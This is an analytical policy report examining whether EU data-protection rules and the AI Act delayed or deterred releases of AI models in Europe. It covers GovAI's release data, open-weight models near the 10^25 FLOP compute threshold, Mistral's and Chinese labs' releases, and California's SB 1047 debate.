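Data protection law also explains the delay of Claude 3 Opus better than the AI Act does. Anthropic would have handled European consumers' conversations directly on the web, whereas businesses using the API carry much of the responsibility for their users' data. The Act's model duties apply in both cases, because selling API access also places a model on the EU market. If Anthropic had been worried about those duties, it would have had reason to hold back the API as well as the web version.

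OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, is the most difficult case for GovAI's conclusion. OpenAI launched it in the UK in the autumn of 2024 but left out the EU. Euronews suggested that the GDPR might be the reason, while the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) relayed reports that pointed to the AI Act. Both accounts are second-hand, and researchers could reasonably classify the case differently.

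Even if the AI Act was the cause, the compute threshold probably was not. The Act's duties for general-purpose models were still about ten months away. Its separate rules on systems that infer people's emotions are more relevant to a voice product, and they apply at any level of compute. Counting this case under the AI Act instead of the GDPR would barely change the totals.

People disagree about how much weight to give the delays. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute quotes study co-author John Lidiard, who wants policymakers to consider late access when they design and apply AI rules. Civil-society groups told TechRepublic that safety should come first. Bard's launch supports both positions, since Europeans got it later but with better privacy controls.

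### What the British comparison adds

The UK's data protection law is largely the same as the EU's, so if its wording alone decided when models arrived, the two markets should have had similar rates of late or missing releases. The EU's rate was four percentage points higher, a difference of roughly 15 releases, so at least that many reached Britain on time but the EU late or never.

GovAI attributes this to EU authorities enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applies to training and running language models. Later evidence from Britain supports this explanation. On 8 October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published the results of its supervision of large AI developers. According to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), ten of them had changed their practices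 or promised to, including all four companies in GovAI's study.

The ICO listed basic weaknesses. Some developers had not identified a specific interest for each type of personal data they processed, or lacked evidence that they needed the data. Others described their training data vaguely or spread privacy information across several documents. They had still been operating in Britain, and the regulator asked them to fix the problems while their models stayed on the market. The UK's lower rate of delay is therefore probably due more to when its regulator acted than to better compliance.

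Britain was stricter with xAI. Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026) reports that the ICO's programme originally covered xAI as an eleventh developer, but the regulator paused that part of the work after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok.

Language may also contribute to the gap. An American company can launch in Britain without translating anything, whereas the EU has 24 official languages. GovAI lists missing language support among the non-regulatory causes, but the headline figures do not show how many of the nine non-regulatory cases were in the EU.

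The AI Act could explain some of the 15 or more models that reached Britain on time but not the EU, since it applies only in the EU. But part of the gap predates the Act. EU customers waited 71 days to use Claude 3 Opus on the web while British customers already had access, and that wait ended before the Act entered into force in August 2024. Meta probably widened the gap too. Assuming Meta made a fifth of the releases, the other three companies' rates of late or missing releases would be about 7% in the EU and 5% in the UK, a difference of six or seven models in eight years.

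### How far the result clears the AI Act

GovAI found no strong evidence linking the AI Act to any delay, but that does not show the Act caused none. The researchers note that the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only ten months of their data, and that enforcement was not in effect during any of it.

The relevant period is longer than the ten months, because companies could anticipate the duties from August 2024 at the latest. For those 22 months, the four companies had lawyers who knew the 10^25 FLOP figure. If fear of the threshold had been keeping models out of Europe, a company or a well-informed reporter should have given that reason in at least a few cases.

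The first five months of 2026 are a more direct test because the duties were binding by then. All four companies' public releases reached the EU and the UK without delay. How surprising this is depends on how many releases there were. At the dataset's average pace, there would have been about 20 releases in five months. If each had an independent 11% chance of reaching the EU late, the chance that none did would be about 10% (0.89^20 ≈ 0.10). With 40 releases, it would be about 1%.

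A company often decides for a whole family of models at once, as Meta did with Llama 4, so the absence of delays is weaker evidence than it would be if each release were a separate decision. Still, delays disappeared once the duties applied, when they should have become more common if the duties deterred releases.

The researchers saw a different threat to European access in some companies' decision to give their most sensitive models only to selected organisations. During those months, these models included OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind and Anthropic's Claude Mythos. They do not count as delayed public releases because they were not released publicly.

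Then, in June, American export controls led Anthropic to pull both Mythos and Claude Fable 5, a related model it had just released for general use. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, dates the government's directive to three days after Fable's launch. The government cited national security, but it and Anthropic disagreed about whether a way around the model's safeguards was serious enough for adversaries to exploit.

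RUSI adds that ten days before the directive, the White House issued an executive order under which the US government would get an exclusive early look at certain models. Participation is voluntary, and a classified threshold determines which models qualify. GovAI concluded that American security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

Europe's rules were also still changing. Markeviciute notes that the European Parliament was considering amendments to make data rules more workable for AI developers, while the EU was reviewing its copyright rules, including those in the AI Act. The data amendments could reduce delays, and the copyright review could add some. Neither depends on a model's training compute.

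### What the figures cannot show about open weights

The study covers 375 releases but doesn't separate open models from closed ones in its headline results. An average over four companies that mostly sell closed models is weak evidence about open-weight releases.

Meta's rate of 26% is the nearest substitute for a rate for open-weight models, since Meta published the weights of most of its language models in the years covered. It is a poor substitute, because a closed-model company that wanted to train on its users' posts might have had the same trouble with the Irish regulator. The rate also includes the Llama models that Meta withheld, and the compute threshold does not explain why it withheld them.

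The headline results also do not separate models by training compute, so an average made up mostly of models the rule barely affects could mask a small effect on the few largest open models.

Because the study compares Europe with the United States, it can detect only delays and withholding specific to Europe. It misses any model that a company cancelled, released without open weights or made smaller everywhere, and it would miss a delay if the company postponed its American launch until the European paperwork was ready.

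Meta's Muse Spark counts as on time because it reached the EU on its launch day, although nobody could download its weights. Delays have declined since 2024, perhaps partly because companies are offering models in forms that are easier to launch in Europe.

### How reliable the causes are

GovAI published the study as a technical report. Its reports receive extensive feedback but no formal peer review, and the authors call their attributions tentative.

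The counts of late models are probably more reliable than the explanations for the delays. Launch dates are usually public, but a company's motive is often known only from what the company says, and it has an interest in how its decision is seen. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that many European policymakers suspected companies of slowing their launches to make a political point, while the companies said they were being prudent. Experts interviewed by Euronews in 2024 also thought that withholding products could be a way to pressure EU policymakers.

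If the policymakers are right, some of the 56 cases belong under strategy, and the study overstates the effect of regulation. This error would not lead the study to understate the AI Act's effect, because a company that wanted to embarrass Brussels in 2024 or 2025 had every reason to blame its newest law. The researchers still found very little evidence against the Act, so that finding is more credible than their total for regulation as a whole.

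The opposite error is possible when a company doesn't disclose its real reason. Its lawyers might advise against a European launch because of the systemic-risk duties, and the company might then cite vague "regulatory uncertainty" or give no reason. Researchers working from public sources would leave the cause open or, if the model handled images or voices, code it as data protection, the usual explanation for such models. The three cases without a reported cause are too few to hide a large effect of this kind, but a mistake among the 56 would be harder to find.

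### The developers outside the sample

The four companies are all American and have large European businesses, so they are among the developers a fine should deter most. GovAI's finding of only weak evidence against the AI Act therefore counts for more than the same finding from a random sample of developers would.

The sample is much less useful for describing open-weight releases in general. It leaves out Mistral, which is based in the EU and cannot easily avoid the Act by launching elsewhere. It also leaves out DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the other Chinese labs that publish many of the most capable open models.

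Such developers may respond to the law by releasing models without the required documents instead of delaying them. AIAL looked for the training-data summaries that the Act requires and found only one Chinese provider that had published one. A study of launch dates would count a model released in Europe without its summary as on time. Summaries are missing for some non-Chinese models too. AIAL found one for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol, though OpenAI might not owe one for Sol if the two share a base model.

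## What Mistral, Chinese laboratories and other developers released

GovAI's sample left out the companies that publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Between August 2024 and October 2026, these were mainly Chinese laboratories and the French company Mistral, though OpenAI also released two models in August 2025. They kept publishing weights after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began that month, and after the Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

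Most of these releases have little bearing on the deterrence argument, though they seem to contradict it. The systemic-risk duties begin at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Publishing a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP shows that a developer can accept the lighter duties below the threshold, but not how it would have treated the heavier ones. It may even have kept the model small to avoid them. Only models above the threshold, or close enough to it to raise legal concerns, can test the argument, and there are few of those.

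### Two years of releases

Most public compute figures come from Epoch AI, which grades each estimate as confident, likely or speculative. Developers often disclose too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI began its search for models above 10^25 FLOP with benchmark scores, picking out any model that scored as well as one known to have passed that amount of compute. This method becomes less reliable each year because the compute needed to reach a given score keeps falling.

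Several of the newest models have no training compute estimate, but Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives their active parameter counts. The usual formula then gives the number of training tokens each model would need to reach 10^25 FLOP.

| Released | Model | Developer | Licence | EU terms | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
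| July 2024, updated November | Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | Non-commercial use only | No exclusion reported | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| December 2024 | HunyuanVideo | Tencent | Tencent's own | Excluded | No estimate |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Some restrictions on use | No exclusion reported | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | Unrestricted | Same as elsewhere | 4.8 × 10^24 |
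| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | Some restrictions on use | No exclusion reported | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Unrestricted | Same as elsewhere | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| August 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | Unrestricted | Same as elsewhere | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| September 2025 | Hunyuan Image 3.0 | Tencent | Tencent's own | Excluded | No estimate |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | Apache 2.0 | Same as elsewhere | 10^25 at 41 trillion tokens |
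| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | Unrestricted | Same as elsewhere | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Unrestricted | Same as elsewhere | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Permissive | No exclusion reported | 10^25 at 16 trillion tokens |
| By September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open weights | No exclusion reported | 10^25 at 42 trillion tokens |
| September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | Open weights | No exclusion reported | 10^25 at 40 trillion tokens |
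| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | Mistral's own, with a limit on hosting | No exclusion reported | 10^25 at 32–34 trillion tokens |

Mistral Large 2 is the only model here with an estimate above the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral published it a week before the AI Act entered into force and released an updated version in November 2024. The Act was law by then, but its duties for model developers were still nine months away, and Mistral has until August 2027 to bring a model of that age into compliance. The update shows that the prospect of the duties did not stop Mistral, but it is not evidence about the effect of the duties once they apply.

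From December 2024 to January 2026, the estimates range from 3.0 × 10^24 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 30% to 58% of the threshold. A developer using as much training compute as it could without crossing the threshold would have had little reason to stop halfway.

A shortage of chips explains the figures better, at least for the Chinese laboratories. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, written after visits to several of them, describes them as having far less compute than American companies, though they can use a larger share of it for training because fewer people use their products. Model design also affects the figures. Alibaba's Qwen3 family, published in April 2025, included a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts flagship with 235 billion, of which only 22 billion are active. Epoch estimates that the dense model took 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the flagship 4.8 × 10^24,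 so the smaller model came closer to the threshold.

OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties began. If it had released them a week earlier, it would have had two more years to comply. OpenAI evidently didn't think the extra time was worth hurrying for, but the models were at half the compute threshold for the heavier duties, so it had only the lighter ones to consider.

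Other Western developers mostly worked at a scale where the systemic-risk duties were unlikely to apply. Google, Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI all released open models in 2025, but Understanding AI judged none of them as good as the best Chinese ones. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2, released in August 2025, has nine billion parameters. Even if all of them were active for every token, Nvidia would have needed about 185 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

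### The models near the threshold

By 2026 the strongest open models were approaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released on 24 April, took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 3% below the threshold. Multiplying 49 billion active parameters by 33 trillion tokens and by six gives the same figure, so the estimate probably covers only the main training run. If later training made up a fifth of the total, the share cited for DeepSeek's R1, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

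A company that meant to stay below the threshold would have left more room for later training, which the law also counts, so a figure just under the limit is less suspicious than it looks. DeepSeek kept improving the model, and any further training would have added to the cumulative total. Tom's Hardware lists an open version labelled 0813, presumably from 13 August 2026.

Mistral Large 4 has the same number of active parameters, 49 billion, by Mistral's count at launch. The number of tokens that would take it to the threshold is therefore

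10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 34 × 10^12

or 34 trillion. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model's documentation gives about 52 billion active parameters, which lowers the figure to 32 trillion.

The number of tokens Mistral used is unknown, but other developers' training runs suggest a likely range. In a table of flagship open models, Tramel (2026) lists 12 trillion tokens for DBRX, which the American company Databricks released in March 2024. The largest runs since then have used about three times as many. The same token counts can be applied to Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, more than twice as many as Mistral Large 4.

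| If the developer used as many tokens as | Tokens | Mistral Large 4 (FLOP) | Kimi K3 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta for Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 4.6 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Meta for Llama 4 Maverick | 22 trillion | 6.5 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek for V4-Pro (implied by Epoch's estimate) | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Alibaba for Qwen3-235B (implied by Epoch's estimate) | 36 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
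| Meta for Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

A rough hardware estimate also suggests that Mistral Large 4 could be on either side of the 10^25 FLOP line. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* reports that Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and Yeniçağ's *Fransız yapay zekâ devi sınırları zorluyor* reports that the training took two months. To reach 10^25 FLOP in 60 days, each chip would have had to average about 5.1 × 10^14 operations a second.

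To reach 10^25 FLOP, each of Mistral's chips had to average about half the peak speed Epoch AI uses for Nvidia's older H800. If the newer Blackwell chips have twice the H800's peak speed, they needed to reach 26% of their peak. Epoch assumes that developers reach between 15% and 35% of peak in the main training run, which would put the total between 6 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Mistral was also still training the model after launch. In an announcement quoted by Tom's Hardware, the company said the later training was "still in flight" and promised large improvements within weeks and months. With more training, a version that started below the threshold could cross it without any change in design.

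Kimi K3 is a clearer case because it would be below 10^25 FLOP only if Moonshot trained it on less than about 16 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used in 2024 for a model that K3 far surpasses. Moonshot may have used so few because chips are scarce in China, but K3's initial training alone probably exceeded the threshold.

Moonshot launched K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to Keenable's *Thirteen open-weight models over 30B now ship permissively*. The EU's systemic-risk duties had by then been binding for almost a year. The Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August, but publishing before that date brought Moonshot no legal advantage, because K3 was too new to qualify for the extra time that older models have to comply.

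These releases and Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October at or near the threshold, count against the strong form of the deterrence argument, because developers did publish the weights of models trained with around 10^25 FLOP once the duties applied. Each release is stronger or weaker evidence depending on whether its developer took the duties seriously.

Differences in the time between a model's launch as a service and the publication of its weights are slight evidence of an effect. Z.ai took three days with GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Moonshot took 11 days with Kimi K3, Mistral took 23 with Large 4, and Meta took about ten weeks with Muse Spark 1.2. The companies with more to lose in Europe took longer, as one would expect if the rules deterred releases. But this is only four models, and Meta and Mistral both cited safety work as a reason for the delay, and they might have done that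 work without any European law.

### Mistral's mixed record

Mistral is based in Paris and sells its models partly on the promise that European customers can run them under European law, so it cannot respond to the AI Act by withholding its models from the EU. If the rules were holding Mistral back, the effect would have to appear as closed weights, smaller models or late releases.

Mistral signed the Code of Practice in 2025, which Meta refused to sign, but it also joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay the Act. These positions are compatible, because a company can dislike a law's timetable and still sign the Code as the easiest way to show that it complies. The EU postponed only the rules on high-risk systems, so model developers got no delay.

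Its releases are mixed as well:

| Date | Model | How Mistral released it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Large 2 | Open weights, non-commercial use only |
| May 2025 | Medium 3 | Closed, sold through Mistral's programming interface |
| December 2025 | Large 3 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| March 2026 | Small 4 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Medium 3.5 | Open weights, modified MIT licence |
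| October 2026 | Large 4 | Open weights, separate licence needed to offer it as a service |

Mistral's 2025 releases could suggest that the rules had a chilling effect. The company released Medium 3 as a closed model in May, three months before the EU duties began. At the end of the announcement, it hinted that it was working on something "large" over the next few weeks and was excited to "open" it (Willison, 2025). The next open model in the Large series, Large 3, came out seven months later, in December, after the duties had begun.

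It is a weak case, because the hint contained no release date and a company worried about the duties had a reason to publish before August. Mistral AI became more open after the Act's duties took effect. When Large 3 appeared, it had the freest licence of any model in the series. heise online's *Mistral AI* reports that the company also published the weights of Medium 3.5 in April 2026, eight months after the duties came into force.

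Mistral offered Large 4, the most informative of these models, as a preview on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. They appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to news.at, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* lists the model as open-weight. In between, the company tested it with security firms, vetted partners and state authorities. Punto Informatico's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the aim was for the open weights to help defenders, not attackers.

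Mistral was cautious because Large 4 could make real cyberattacks easier, as the company concedes. Mistral advertises it for security work, and the model scored 82% on one test of finding and repairing software flaws, which Mistral called the highest result of any model. The company says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but that is its own measurement, and users who download the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Mistral gives a specialised security version only to selected partners, including Orange Cyberdefense.

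If Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, the Code commits Mistral to testing whether it helps with cyberattacks. The Commission could classify the model this way even if it falls below the compute threshold. Mistral's documents do not show how the company classifies it, according to news.at. Either way, Mistral is among the developers most exposed to the Commission's enforcement, and it published the weights of a model with acknowledged cyber capabilities three months after the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

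Large 4's licence is narrower than Large 3's. It allows commercial use and further training, but a company needs a separate agreement with Mistral to offer the model to others as a service. The Commission does not count such a licence as free, so Mistral gave up the open-source exemption regardless of how much compute it used to train the model. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) names Large 4 as the replacement for Large 3, which Mistral retired from its own service at the end of October 2026.

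Commercial reasons explain this better than the Act does. Mistral earns money by running its models for customers and adapting them to particular industries, and a cloud company that offered Large 4 more cheaply would take some of that business. Open weights also help a company that trails the leaders. The preview of Large 4 scored 38 on the Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark from Artificial Analysis, while at least five Chinese open models scored between 39 and 46. Customers would have had little reason to choose Large 4 if Mistral had kept it closed.

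Fines would also be less of a burden for Mistral than for Meta. At a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine would be €30 million, or 1% of the €3 billion it raised from investors in September 2026. Mistral's willingness to publish is therefore limited evidence of what a much larger company would do.

### Tencent's exclusion of three markets

The clearest regional exclusion outside Meta is in the Chinese internet company Tencent's licences for its Hunyuan models. The licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, which generates three-dimensional objects, states in its first lines that the agreement "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea" (Tencent (2025)). Tencent used the same sentence in its licences for HunyuanVideo in December 2024 and Hunyuan Image 3.0 in September 2025.

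Tencent's clause is stricter than Meta's, which let companies based elsewhere sell products in the EU. It grants no rights at all in the three markets, which is much closer to what the Commission's guidelines require of a developer that does not want to count as a provider in the EU. Tencent was using this wording seven months before the guidelines appeared.

Many users who download a model are unsure what its licence allows. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a forum for image-generation software, Arunderan asked whether someone living in the EU could use HunyuanVideo at all, or put its videos on YouTube. Arunderan had heard a rumour that a video maker had taken down a clip because of the licence.

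A compute threshold cannot explain why Tencent excluded Britain and South Korea as well as the EU, because neither country had a general AI statute in force in December 2024. Britain shares most of the EU's data protection law, and South Korea has a strict law of its own. All three models also generate images, video or 3D objects, and the training data for such models is the most likely to include recognisable people and copyrighted pictures. Developers usually train these models with far less compute than a leading language model. The AI Act may have been among Tencent's reasons for excluding the EU, but the licences give no reason, and concern about privacy or copyright fits all three markets.

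Other Chinese companies judged the same risks differently. In *License...?*, a complaint on the page of one of Tencent's models, CyborgPaloma contrasted the model's licence with that of Alibaba's Qwen-Image, which CyborgPaloma described as completely open. European law applied equally to both, so the exclusion partly reflected how much risk Tencent was willing to take.

### Chinese laboratories that close their best models

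Alibaba's releases are the best evidence for deterrence in this record. It released the weights of Qwen3-235B, which was trained with an estimated 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but offered Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, only to paying customers. Epoch estimates that Qwen3-Max used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. As the deterrence argument predicts, Alibaba opened the model below the threshold and kept the larger one above it closed, a month after the duties began.

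Several facts weaken the case that the AI Act kept Qwen3-Max closed. Epoch labels the model's compute estimate speculative, so the model may not have crossed the threshold. Alibaba had also released Qwen2.5-Max as a closed model in January 2025, well before the duties applied. It kept both models closed everywhere, including in China, where the Act has no force. A European rule would be a reason to exclude Europe from a release, as Tencent did, rather than to withhold the weights worldwide.

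Chinese companies also kept their best models closed at far lower levels of compute. In May 2024 the start-up 01.AI published the weights of Yi-1.5-34B and, on the same day, launched a stronger model, Yi-Large, as a paid service. Epoch roughly estimates that Yi-Large took 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a fifth of the threshold. Alibaba seems to have made a similar choice. Its closed Qwen3-Max scored about six points higher on Epoch's Capabilities Index than the comparable version of its open-weight Qwen3-235B.

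Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, while Alibaba kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed. The models scored 151.6 and 149.1 on the index, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so they were about equally strong. Alibaba can sell access through its large cloud business, whereas a young company such as Moonshot gains more from being widely used.

### The distance between open and closed models

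If compute-triggered rules were holding back the best open models, those models should be falling further behind closed ones. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch measured this gap on the Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. They considered the leader significantly better unless the open model scored higher in at least 5% of repeated samples of the benchmark data.

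On average, the open models were four months behind. The lag was six months under a stricter rule that required the open model's own score to be higher. The average difference in score was eight points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch's earlier study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months and a gap of seven points, so open models fell slightly further behind after the duties began. This is consistent with the rules discouraging open releases, but the change is small, and the comparison is between an average over almost three years and one over five months. American companies also greatly increased their spending on closed models in that period, which would have widened the gap without any European law.

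The threshold has not capped what open developers can achieve, either. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2, within the margin of error of the 150 that GPT-5 had reached less than six months earlier. Epoch's figures imply that Moonshot used about an eleventh of OpenAI's training compute, although the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. A laboratory could stay under 10^25 FLOP and still be only a few months behind.

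Another reason the lag is a poor measure of deterrence is that Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. If Meta or Mistral had withheld a strong model because of the Act, a Chinese release of similar quality could have kept Epoch's average almost unchanged.

### Publishing without complying

Chinese developers have largely stayed out of the EU's system. No large Chinese laboratory was among the first to sign the Code, and AIAL found only one Chinese provider that had published a training-data summary.

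The summary is one of the cheaper duties, since a developer can fill in the Commission's template without running any tests. A company that has not filled it in has probably not prepared the much more expensive evaluations and risk assessments for a systemic-risk model either. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, which may well be the largest open-weight model published since the duties began, doesn't show that the duties are light. Moonshot may have met them, or it may have expected no penalty for ignoring them.

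Releases by companies that engage with the Commission are therefore better evidence. Mistral signed the Code and published Large 4. OpenAI signed it and published gpt-oss, though that model is well below the threshold. Meta did not sign, but it filed a training summary for Muse Spark and later published Muse Spark Open.

Outsiders have trouble judging compliance even among these companies. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), a project supported by the Dutch Research Council, found no training code, technical paper or datasheet for Mistral Large 3, which has the most permissive licence of any of Mistral's large models. The Act does not require Mistral to publish those documents, but without them outsiders cannot check how much compute went into the model.

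Uneven compliance could indirectly discourage open releases. Mistral pays for testing and legal advice that a Chinese competitor may be skipping, and the competitor's free models are available to the same European customers. So far this has not stopped Mistral from publishing open models.

The situation could change if the Commission starts fining Chinese developers. A company with few European customers might then comply, ignore the fine, or bar European use in its licence, as Tencent does. Barring European use would cost the company almost nothing, and Europeans would lose the legal right to use models they could still easily download.

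## California's bills: the predictions and what followed

Critics made some of their strongest predictions about open weights in response to California's SB 1047. The state legislature passed the bill in 2024 with a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. Companies, investors and members of Congress warned that it would end the release of large open-weight models, and the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold but requires much less of developers.

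### What SB 1047 would have required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. According to Understanding AI's July 2024 article *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, so the two conditions were almost equivalent at first. As computing became cheaper, more models would have met the compute condition but not the cost condition. A state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027, but the dollar figure would have changed only with inflation.

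Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test for serious dangers, take reasonable care to add safeguards, and try to make sure any harm could be traced back to the model. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

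The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or harm on a similar scale, such as $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

The state's attorney general could have sued developers for violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million, far below the roughly $5 billion that Meta could owe under the AI Act. But the attorney general could also have sought damages, including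 punitive damages, and the bill set no limit on them. The bill would also have voided licence terms that passed this liability on to people who downloaded a model.

### The shutdown duty

Nobody can switch off downloaded copies of a model, so no open-weight developer could have complied with a shutdown duty that covered them.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, had said that its shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in open-source AI companies, replied in a letter of 2 August that the draft set this limit for derivatives of a model but not for the model itself. The legislature then settled the matter by defining a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and any copies the developer controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon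 Valley* (2024) described the duty in the same way.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had objected to the shutdown duty for another reason. She wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model if its developer "could pull the plug at any time". Under the final text, a start-up would have faced this problem if it used a closed model through the developer's servers, but not if it ran a downloaded copy on its own machines. Closed developers can already cut off customers.

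People who use open models shared the suspicion of the shutdown clause. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied a sample of discussions from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own computers. Members saw the "kill switch" as incompatible with open distribution, and some thought companies were using safety as an excuse to shut out competitors. Others suggested that companies published weights partly to make regulation harder, since enforcement is pointless once a model has been widely copied. If so, the prospect of a law could speed up open releases, but the study did not test the members' speculation.

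### Responsibility for modified copies

Understanding AI described the rules on modified copies as a bigger threat to open weights than the shutdown duty. Users can fine-tune away a model's safeguards, so if Meta had to certify that modified versions were safe, it might have been able to comply only by keeping the weights private.

Under the final bill, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. The original developer would have remained responsible for "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

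The bill's odd definition of a fine-tuned derivative included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) read the clause the same way in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. At 2024 prices, $10 million bought about 10^25 operations, probably more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 70B. Read literally, the clause left out a copy whose safeguards someone had spent a few thousand dollars removing, the case that most worried open-source developers.

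The original developer could still have been liable in such a case. The developer had to consider, in its testing, what others might do to the model, including removing its safeguards, and the attorney general could have argued that the original model had materially enabled the harm. The bill required reasonable care, and no court had decided what that means for a product anyone can alter.

### The warnings about open source

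Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, set out the company's objections in a letter to Wiener. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and said that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests the bill required. Wiener answered that the bill did not cover start-ups or ban open-sourcing.

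Google told legislators that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI* (2024). More than 130 start-up founders also signed a letter against it, partly because start-ups that cannot afford to train a large model depend on companies such as Meta to provide one. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, they most feared that Meta would close its models to reduce its liability.

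The open-source organisations were less hostile. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's goals and its plan for a public computing cluster, but asked Wiener to change how the bill assigned responsibility. They compared a model developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will use the program to write a ransom note. They also worried that start-ups and universities would soon train models above the threshold.

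Understanding AI added that it was unclear whether a developer sued over a cyberattack could cite the model's usefulness to defenders, so cautious lawyers would advise against releasing the weights of any covered model.

Some supporters accepted that the bill might stop releases. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if it stopped a company from releasing a model, the company should have been stopped. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reported that the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed the bill, but that dozens of other academics signed a letter saying it would hamper their research.

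### What the amendments changed

Wiener narrowed the bill twice, first as it moved from the state Senate to the Assembly and again in August, after the letters arrived.

| Objection | Earlier draft | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| The rules would cover more models every year | Included any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024 | Only models above both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million |
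| Developers cannot guarantee safety | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Reasonable care |
| Company officers could face prosecution | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance |
| Nobody can shut down downloaded copies | Unclear for the original model | Only copies the developer controls |
| Minor modifications would bring in start-ups | No minimum cost for fine-tuning | Minimum cost of $10 million |
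| Officials could move the threshold freely | A new state division would set the criteria | An agency would set the compute figures, subject to approval by a board with a seat for the open-source community |

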